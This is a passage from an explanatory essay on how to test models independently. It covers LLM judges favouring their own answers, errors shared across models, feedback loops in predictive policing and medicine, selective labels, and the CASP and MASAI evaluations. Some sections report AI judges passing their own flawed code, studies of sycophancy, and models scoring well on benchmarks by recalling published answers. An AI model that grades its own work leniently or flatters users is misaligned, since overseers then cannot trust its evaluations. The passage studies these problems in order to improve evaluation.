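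On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming, most judges clearly favoured themselves, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was still the most accurate of the 12, with 97% of its verdicts on code correct, and a ratio of 20 implies that it wrongly passed at most 5% of other models' failures. Someone who knew only its overall accuracy could not have told that it favoured its own code.

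A model that is good at programming may fail only on hard problems, where any judge would find the mistakes difficult to see. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and fell to zero in the easiest. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following task but didn't eliminate it.

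A judge model may prefer its own inferior answer because it doesn't know the correct one, which would also make it bad at judging other answers to that question. The term "self-preference" instead suggests that the judge recognises its own work and rewards it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to prefer the replacement, its preference has nothing to do with authorship.

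Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured exceeded this control. For example, on a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 28% chance of being the better answer, but gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. But on questions of general academic knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers.

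The two studies are compatible. The average effect can be small even if a few models show a large one. Roytburg and colleagues also tested mostly older models and used head-to-head comparisons, while Pombal and colleagues used separate verdicts on each criterion. The remedy depends on the explanation. A developer can fix a judge's bias towards its own work by using a judge from another company, but if the original judge can't answer the question, switching helps only if the new one can.

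### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

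Some of this agreement is harmless. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the marking model inflated the scores of weaker models because it counted wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It also underrated better models. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use today's models to evaluate stronger ones.

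More recently, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of judge would make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, they compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning, with three fast, inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The test used 5,003 answer-criterion pairs that people had already judged, including chemistry answers, medical advice, essays by language learners and short excerpts from conversations.

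The decision models were far cheaper than the language models and often about as accurate, but the two groups tended to make the same errors. Where Jev, one of the decision models, disagreed most confidently with the human verdict, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

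This left little benefit from the sensible plan of letting the cheap judge handle easy cases and sending doubtful ones to a language model. Even with the cut-off between them chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive models from the same three companies also made the same errors.

An "error" here means a disagreement with human raters, who may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down. A teacher, for example, might make allowances for a learner that are not in the rubric. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than people did. On the learners' essays, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the human grade about 15% of the time, while one human rater matched the others 51% of the time. If the judges were just applying the written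 rubric more strictly, some of their shared errors would come from reading the rules the same way. That reading would still be wrong for predicting what teachers think, and polling more judges would not correct it.

### Is judging by models circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make a broader objection in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They argue that a language model's verdict on another model's claim is just another claim of the same type, so using it as evidence makes the justification "circular by construction". In their view, neither a better judge model nor calibration would fix this.

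They support this with a theorem about AI agents, systems in which a language model calls on tools such as databases or other models. The theorem assumes that the system treats the agent's claims and its tools' outputs as interchangeable, that it accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and that model-generated claims can affect how much confidence it places in other claims. For example, an agent might propose that a task is risky and then call a "risk expert" that is itself a language model. If the expert agrees, the system records the agreement as if somebody had observed the risk, so model-generated claims help certify one another.

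Labelling both a database lookup and a model's opinion as "tool result" is a real mistake, because it hides a difference that should affect how software treats them. Romanchuk and Bondar state that their theorem applies only to systems built this way, and that labelling the tools by type would prevent the problem.

Their conclusion about judges in general doesn't follow. They define a step as adding support only if it brings in new observations or rules of inference that somebody has validated, so a model's verdict adds none by definition. But two claims of the same type can have different errors. A second witness can corroborate the first, even though both give testimony. In the example above, a judge that caught 90% of errors raised the chance that an answer was right from 80% to 97%, having seen only the answer.

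The objection does apply to the 90% itself. Somebody has to find out how many errors the judge catches, and the judge can't supply that number. Asking a further model only moves the question along. Pombal and colleagues got their numbers from programs that ran the code, and Rao and Callison-Burch got theirs from human raters. Once such numbers exist, even a poor judge becomes useful. If people know that it passes 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and it passes 90% of a model's answers overall, they can work out the model's true accuracy:

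$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{0.90 - 0.70}{0.95 - 0.70} = 80\%.$$

The correction is fragile when the judge is poor. If people thought the judge passed only 60% of wrong answers, the correction would give about 86%. The rates can also differ between models, as GPT-5's verdicts on its own code show, so Kim and colleagues recommend measuring them separately for each pair of model and judge. The correction also recovers only the average, so it can't identify which of the passed answers are wrong.

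The quality of the outside evidence varies a lot. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, used a language model to audit decisions by an AI content moderator there. They gave the auditor the site's written rules and asked whether those rules could support each decision. In a representative sample, the auditor classified 92% of decisions as supportable, although the moderator's agreement with human moderators was only 46% on a standard measure that combines misses and false alarms. A natural suspicion is that the auditor approved another model's decisions too readily.

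They offer four replies, some stronger than others. One is that an auditor biased towards the moderator would have produced a low figure. This seems backwards, since such an auditor would approve more decisions. Another is that the share of decisions the auditor called ambiguous fell from 18% to 7% when it was given a fuller version of the same rules. This shows that the auditor responded to the rules, but not that it applied them correctly. A third compares two signals that both come from the auditor.

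The remaining reply relies on human ratings. When 121 respondents rated 30 cases, their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's scores. This is real outside evidence, but it is limited, because with 30 cases the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

A separate test by O'Herlihy and Català comes closer to the measurement needed in the example. They planted bad decisions among good ones and counted how many the auditor caught with help from a program that checked whether the cited rules existed. The auditor and the program together caught 93.5% of the 123 decisions that had simply been reversed, but only 70% of the 77 that came with a spurious justification. The auditor did worst when a decision stretched a real rule to cover a case it didn't fit. A single catch rate for a judge can therefore mislead, because the rate depends on the kind of error.

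*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to score 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The judge was one of the eight models, and it received the best score. An outside model, DeepSeek V3, rated 582 of the responses and was slightly more lenient than the judge on average, which counts against a general bias towards Gemini models. This doesn't rule out a bias towards the judge's own responses, and Keough acknowledges that there are too few data to settle that question.

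Keough also checked the judge against human ratings of 73 responses and reports good agreement with the raters' consensus. But Keough was one of the five raters, three of the five were members of Keough's family, and the raters agreed with one another much less than the judge agreed with their consensus. Keough therefore treats the ratings as a consistency check, not as independent ground truth. Five strangers who didn't know what Keough hoped to find could have rated the same responses in an afternoon or two, and their ratings would have been considerably stronger evidence.

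## What happens when a model changes the outcomes that judge it?

When people act on a model's forecasts, they can change what happens or what anyone records, so the model can look accurate partly because people believed it. This can happen even when no AI judge wrote the answers, as when a police force tests a model against recorded crime or a hospital tests one against patient outcomes.

### Patrols that find what the program forecast

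Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 60 recorded incidents from district A and 40 from district B. Each day a program forecasts that the next recorded incident will be in the district with more records. The police send their only patrol there, and it records one incident. After 100 days, all 100 forecasts have been correct, and A's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80% (160 of 200).

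The patrol would have found an incident in B on any of those days too, so the likelihood ratio between "A has more crime" and "the districts have equal crime" is 1, as it was for Roxanne's fuel gauge. If the police had started with 40 records from A and 60 from B, the program would have an equally perfect record of forecasting crime in B.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, concluded from data on Oakland, California, that crime-forecasting software is "predicting future policing, not future crime". They compared police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of such software,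 on the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that patrols find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those extra crimes to its data, it assigned an increasing probability to crime being concentrated in the targeted areas.

No police force acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021) reported that there had been few independent studies of real forecasts, because the companies had not released their raw data. Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that the simulated loop doesn't depend on the survey, because even representative records become unrepresentative once patrols follow the forecasts and find extra crime.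 Lum is right, but the strength of the loop depends on how much extra crime patrols are assumed to find, which here is 20%.

### A correction for the loop

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less rigid system, which chooses the district to patrol at random, with each district's chance proportional to its recorded crime. If two districts have equal crime but A starts with 60 records and B with 40, A's share of the records eventually settles at a random value, with a 95% chance of being between about 50% and 70%. New records don't tend to move the share towards the correct 50%. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district's share eventually approaches 100%.

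This can take a very long time. If both districts start with 50 records, Ensign and colleagues' formulas imply that the second would typically need something like a trillion recorded incidents to reach a 90% share. The loop runs much faster if the program discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts for 1,000 days, with each record having a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The simulated police eventually sent every patrol to one district, which had only 57% of the two districts' drug crime.

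Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because residents can call the police regardless of where the patrols are. If such reports are accurate and count for half the data, the formula for the version without disappearing records gives the busier Oakland district a long-run share of about 60%, close to the correct 57%. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that the police mainly discover themselves.

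To correct it, Ensign and colleagues propose deleting discovered incidents in proportion to how often patrols visit. Let *s* be the share of patrols that go to A, and let λ be the chance that a patrol finds an incident in a given district. The police delete each new record from A with probability *s*, and each new record from B with probability 1 − *s*. The remaining records then accumulate in the ratio

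$$s\,\lambda_A\,(1-s) \;:\; (1-s)\,\lambda_B\,s \;=\; \lambda_A : \lambda_B,$$

which no longer depends on where the patrols go. The police can do this without altering the program itself, and in the simulations it brought PredPol's forecasts close to the true ratio. But if 90% of patrols go to A and crime is equal, they throw away 82% of what the patrols find. Giving each record a weight that shrinks as patrols become more frequent would avoid the waste.

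Neither method works in the opening example, where no patrol ever visits B. The police would delete every new record from A and have none from B. Both methods also assume that patrols find crime at its true rate. If officers in A search more people per hour, the records will still exaggerate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if this assumption is false.

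Real cities are also less regular than the model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore to simulate three systems. Bias grew in most scenarios, but could subside and intensify again as crime patterns changed. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of predictive policing and gives a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example.

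### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the problem of **selective labels**, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Bail is another example. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, defendants who can't raise the bail a judge sets may stay in jail. Nobody then finds out whether they would have committed a crime or missed their trial if released.

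Suppose a model recommends lending to 700 of 1,000 applicants and refusing 300. The bank follows its advice, and 35 of the 700 borrowers default. The model was right about the other 665. It may have been right about anywhere from none to all of the 300 refusals, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. More applicants would not narrow this range if the bank kept following the model.

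The bank could guess how refused applicants would have done by looking at borrowers who resemble them on paper. But *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that decision-makers often act on information missing from the data. A judge may release one of two defendants with identical files because his employer came to court to speak for him, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of how the other defendant would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can obtain exact answers by assuming that the recorded facts account for which cases are observed, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

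Some kinds of cases have almost no chance of having their outcomes observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of comatose patients whose doctors stop life support because they expect no recovery, which leaves unknown whether the patients would have recovered. When experts consistently decide such cases the same way, the paper proposes using their decision in place of the missing outcome. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but if they share a mistake, the model will learn it as ground truth.

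Two recent studies of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest examined how often doctors might be making such a mistake in their forecasts. A model trained on the same patients would inherit any errors. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. For 63.8% of these patients, at least one expert thought that continued treatment would have given the patient a 1% or better chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. All the reviewers agreed on this for only 15.9% of patients, and they all put the chance below 10% for 85.8%. These are opinions about something nobody could observe, and the experts had formed their judgement in a profession where doctors often withdraw life support from patients with bad signs.

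In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) observed the outcomes of 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year after the arrest, 33 had a good outcome. Single warning signs were unreliable. For example, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had lacked two basic eye reflexes in the first week. But none of those who did well had two or more bad signs within 14 days, so a self-fulfilling prophecy probably doesn't explain all of the link between bad signs and death. This result rests on at most 33 patients, however, and is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

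### Forecasts that settle where they can't be refuted

A forecast can help to cause the outcome that everyone later sees. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions **performative**. In one of their examples, a bank charges higher interest to an applicant who seems likely to default, and the extra interest makes default more likely.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads to enough extra interest to add half a point to the default rate. The bank forecasts 10%, and 15% default. It retrains the model, which now forecasts 15%, and 17.5% default. The forecasts keep rising until they match the outcomes they produce:

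$$p = 10\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 20\%.$$

A forecast that 20% will default is exactly right, and further retraining doesn't change it. But half of these defaults would not have happened at the ordinary interest rate.

Perdomo and colleagues call this a **performatively stable** point. In general, a model with weights θ* is stable if

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^{*})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

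where 𝒟(θ*) is the distribution of cases that arises when people act on that model, and ℓ is the error on a case. In words, no other model of the same kind would have done better on the data that this one helped to produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) puts the point in terms of refutation: the data that a stable model induces cannot show that it is less than optimal. Retraining reaches such a point if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and small changes to the model have small enough effects on the world. Otherwise it may never settle.

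The outcomes do test forecasts, since they refuted the one of 10%. They support the claim that 20% of these borrowers will default under the bank's present policy, but not the claim that 20% would default whatever the policy. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework doesn't include the case where nobody deploys the model, so it can't define the effect of deployment.

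Choosing the model with the smallest error doesn't help either. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, the coin might land heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, with each point above that adding a tenth of a point. The stable forecast is then about 72.2%. But a forecast of 75% has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

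### A model that harms patients and scores better

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a medical model's score can improve because it is harming patients. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

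With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the results could look like this:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. The AUC would also have risen, without harm, if the hospital had previously treated nobody and the treatment helped the patients with the best outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that had treated everyone alike. They used simulations and no patient data, so they show that such harm can happen under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does.

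A calibration check would have caught the change, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But a model that was calibrated before deployment will also lose calibration if doctors use it to save lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

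A hospital that sees poor calibration may retrain the model, which removes the warning that poor calibration gave. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without ECMO, and the retrained model gives such patients a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, nobody at the hospital will notice that it could now save patients like them.

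A useful model can also look inaccurate. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital might then withdraw a model that is helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could affect how to interpret the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model, though only if clinicians acted on its alerts. Even so, *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review of models in clinical use, recommends AUC and calibration as part of assessing a model's impact.

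### What it costs to find out

The most direct remedy is to ignore the model in some randomly chosen cases. The police could send one patrol in five to a district picked by coin toss and estimate crime only from those patrols. The bank could lend to 30 of the 300 applicants it would have refused. If 12 of them defaulted, it could estimate that about 40% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. That would put the model's accuracy at about 78.5%, with a plausible range of roughly 73% to 84%, but the bank would have made 12 bad loans to find out. In court the same method could do much more harm, and few people would accept a judge releasing apparently dangerous defendants by lottery. The judge could randomise only the borderline cases, but would then learn only about those.

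A hospital can instead keep a random **hold-out set** of patients whose doctors never see the model's scores. In the radiotherapy example, these patients would all be treated as before, and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours would survive, compared with 20% among patients whose doctors saw the scores. The hospital would discover the harm and could retrain the model on the hold-out patients, whose care it had not influenced. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares a random hold-out to a clinical trial, but notes that these patients lose any benefit of the scores. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) says the set must be large enough to produce an accurate model, but not so large that too many people go without scores. It adds that the hospital can't substitute patients who received a score but no treatment.

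*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that hold-out sets are generally necessary for monitoring and updating clinical models. The ethical objection to withholding scores from some patients is weaker when nobody yet knows whether the scores help, because those patients may turn out to be better off. Doctors who see scores for some patients may start treating the others differently too, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise by caregiver, giving only some caregivers access to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

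Researchers can also use existing records to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment, adjusting for differences between the patients who received it and those who didn't. This avoids experimenting on patients, but it works only if the records include everything important that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, which researchers can't confirm from the records alone. It also requires some similar patients who received each treatment. Once a hospital has refused ECMO to every transplant patient, its new records include no transplant patients who received it. To estimate whether ECMO would have saved the patients who were refused, researchers would have to rely on older records or on hospitals that don't follow the model.

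## What makes a test of an opaque model independent?

A hold-out group keeps a model from influencing the outcomes that people use to judge it. That breaks one link between a model and its test, but there are others. A test can be independent of a model in five ways:

- Its cases played no part in building the model. Ideally they also come from another place, time or population, which makes the test an **external validation**. Wu and Zhang held out a tenth of their photographs, but these came from the same two kinds of source as the rest.
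- Its ground truth comes from a method that doesn't share the model's assumptions. The A-Lab's didn't, because the same calculations supplied both the targets and the patterns for recognising them.
- Its timing keeps the answers away from the model and its makers, either because nobody knows them yet or because someone is keeping them secret. SWE-bench Verified lacked this, since the programmers' fixes were public.
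- Its judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides that an output is right, is neither the model nor something with the same blind spots.
- Its judge has nothing to gain from a pass.

A test can have one kind of independence without another. A company's own engineers can run a blind test, and an auditor with no stake in the result can mark a model against answers that have been online for years, which the model may have seen in training. Each kind of independence removes a way for a bad model to pass, which makes the test more severe. The cases, ground truth and timing affect the evidence of reliability that Ortmann asks for, while the judge's identity and interests affect whether the evaluators deserve trust.

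### Predicting shapes that nobody has published

Structural biologists have run a contest with most of these features every two years since 1994. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), research groups predict the shapes of proteins and other large molecules before anyone publishes the measured shapes. For the 2026 round, experimenters told the organisers which structures they expected to make public by September (CASP, 2026). The organisers planned to release the molecules' sequences from late April to the end of July, and groups had until the end of August to submit predictions. Assessors then compared the predictions with the measurements.

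For single proteins, a standard score is the global distance test, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and works out what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the size of a small atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8\right).$$

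A prediction with 75%, 92%, 98% and 99% of its amino acids within those distances would score 91.

CASP does well, though not perfectly, on all five kinds of independence. Its cases are new structures, and the organisers look especially for molecules without close relatives among the published ones, because a network can predict the structure of a close relative by imitating the published one. Miao (2026), in *RNA Puzzles*, calls data leakage a real risk for a related contest on RNA, and distinguishes between targets that a model could have learned from its data and targets that are new to it.

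The ground truth comes from X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, but predictions have begun to influence it. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), who organised the 2024 round, report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that predictions are now sometimes good enough to help experimenters correct small errors, and that an assessor suggested possible improvements to three measured structures. This does little harm as long as somebody compares both versions with the raw data, as that assessor did.

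Entrants can't look up a structure that nobody has published. Laboratories can now solve some RNA structures very quickly, so the organisers planned a shorter deadline for those.

CASP's judges are outside scientists who are not allowed to compete in the category they assess. They work in the same field as the entrants, and CASP's advisory board includes developers of leading methods, such as John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold 2. But a US public agency, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, sponsors the contest. The organisers also publish all the predictions, so anyone who suspects bias in the judging can redo the scoring.

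### From AlphaFold 2 to the 2026 round

AlphaFold 2 entered CASP in 2020, and the median score of the best prediction for each target rose above 90. For many proteins, the predictions matched the experimental structures about as closely as experimental error allowed. CASP pointed out at the time that the targets were single proteins or parts of them, not complexes of several molecules. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company has since dissolved the team, although its database and prediction server remain available. Moult told Randolph that many related problems, such as predicting how proteins switch between shapes, are not fully solved.

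In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) say that by 2024 predictions of single proteins had little room left for improvement in the backbone, though they don't say this of local details. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, predictors missed none of the folds, or overall shapes, of the 54 proteins and parts of proteins they faced that year. Even if these had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5.4%. They were not a random sample, because they were all molecules whose structures somebody had managed to measure. Nobody has measured the structures of most proteins in AlphaFold's database, which gives Zakharova's trilemma its force.

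Results in other categories were much worse. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that almost all RNA predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known, and that deep learning did no better than older methods. AlphaFold 3 did best at placing small drug-like molecules on proteins, but only about half of its placements were accurate enough for a chemist deciding what to make next. Most of those proteins were already well-known drug targets, and performance drops sharply on new ones. The contest is therefore much stronger evidence for claims about single proteins than for the slogan that AI has solved protein folding.

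The latest round of CASP ended with a conference in Rome that opened on 30 November 2026. Part-way through the season, CASP listed 269 registered groups. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their outputs.

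Ranking first shows that a method beat its rivals, but not that its predictions deserve belief. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes in 2024 were very difficult, and that each group, including the winner, got only about a quarter of those right.

CASP targets are much less useful as a test once the answers are public. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a recent benchmark in which general-purpose AI models, given the conditions of early CASP rounds, beat the best automated methods of that time. But those structures have been public for years, and the models seem to have learned from large amounts of biological data. Ouyang, who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with stronger controls, attributes the results to recall. Even if the cases, ground truth and scoring match the original contest, the timing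 is no longer independent, because the models make their predictions after the answers have been published.

### A confidence score that earned its trust

AlphaFold also outputs a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100 for every amino acid. It estimates how well the predicted distances between that amino acid and its neighbours will match the measured structure. Taken alone, the score deserves little trust, because the same network produces both the prediction and the score. Researchers came to trust it because they repeatedly compared it with measured structures.

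In 2024, a group called MassiveFold generated about 8,040 predictions per target, and entrants had to pick out the most accurate ones without seeing the answer. Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked at 24 single-protein targets on which the predictions varied widely in quality. Choosing by AlphaFold 2's own score would typically have given a prediction 0.02 points less accurate than the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The better outside methods typically fell short by about 0.05. So the model's estimate of its own accuracy was better than an outside estimate. A score can therefore come from the model being tested, as long as the check on that score is independent.

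The score is less useful where two proteins meet, because each protein can have the right shape while the two fit together wrongly. AlphaFold has other scores for these interfaces, but they are not probabilities. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts them into well-calibrated probabilities that an interface meets a standard of quality. It uses isotonic calibration, which replaces each raw score with the share of similar-scoring predictions that turned out good, while never giving a higher raw score a lower probability. For example, if 60% of predictions with a raw score near 0.8 were good, 0.8 would become 60%. The correction needs measured structures, and it may not hold for kinds of complex that are rare among them.

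A high confidence score from AlphaFold does not rule out other shapes. If a protein switches between two shapes, AlphaFold can predict one confidently and correctly without revealing the other.

General-purpose AI agents have not earned the same trust in their own judgement. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search biological databases, but did much worse without them. When choosing the best of their own attempts, the agents did barely better than chance.

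### A trial with 105,934 women

A blind contest shows how accurate a model's outputs are. A hospital also needs to know what will happen when its staff use them, because doctors may follow a wrong output or ignore a right one. The MASAI trial in Sweden studied this in breast cancer screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

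The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
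| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a main result of 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 with AI support and 93 without. This is the best single estimate, but the trial doesn't establish a reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If both methods had the same underlying rate of interval cancers, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time.

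The researchers aimed to show **non-inferiority**, meaning that AI-supported reading is not worse than the standard by more than a stated margin, here 20%. The whole confidence interval therefore had to lie below 1.20, and it did. By a standard approximation, a method that really caused 20% more interval cancers would have had only about a 2.5% chance of passing, so the pass is good evidence against a harm that large. The test was also hard to pass, because there were so few interval cancers that a method exactly as good as double reading would have passed only about 22% of the time.

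The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group:

$$\frac{338}{338 + 82} \approx 80.5\%, \qquad \frac{262}{262 + 93} \approx 73.8\%.$$

The AI group therefore had 65 more known cancers in total. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the difference was probably due to cancers in the control group that nobody had found yet. Some of the extra cancers found with AI would have become dangerous, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, but finding them would still raise the measured sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds would help separate the two kinds.

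Interval cancers are the better ground truth because they come to light after screening, usually when a woman notices a symptom, whereas a radiologist who has seen the AI's marks helps decide which cancers screening finds. The timing was also independent, because nobody knew the outcomes when the radiologists read the scans, and the researchers had named their main outcome in advance. The cases were new scans from women attending ordinary screening.

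Doctors diagnosed interval cancers during ordinary care, but the trial's own researchers analysed the results. A charity, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the researchers. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, also works as a consultant at a mammography unit run by Unilabs, and any screening provider could benefit from the 44% cut in reading work that the team had reported earlier. That interest is weaker than a software company's interest in its own product.

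The trial tested one version of one system working with radiologists, and didn't test whether anyone should believe the AI's verdict by itself. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist must still read every scan.

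### When nobody can look up the answer

Astronomers who make a picture of a black hole can't compare it with a closer view. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to act roughly like one dish the size of the Earth. There are only a few dishes, so most of the information needed for a picture is missing, and many very different pictures fit the data. An imaging program has to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the source is compact and its brightness varies smoothly.

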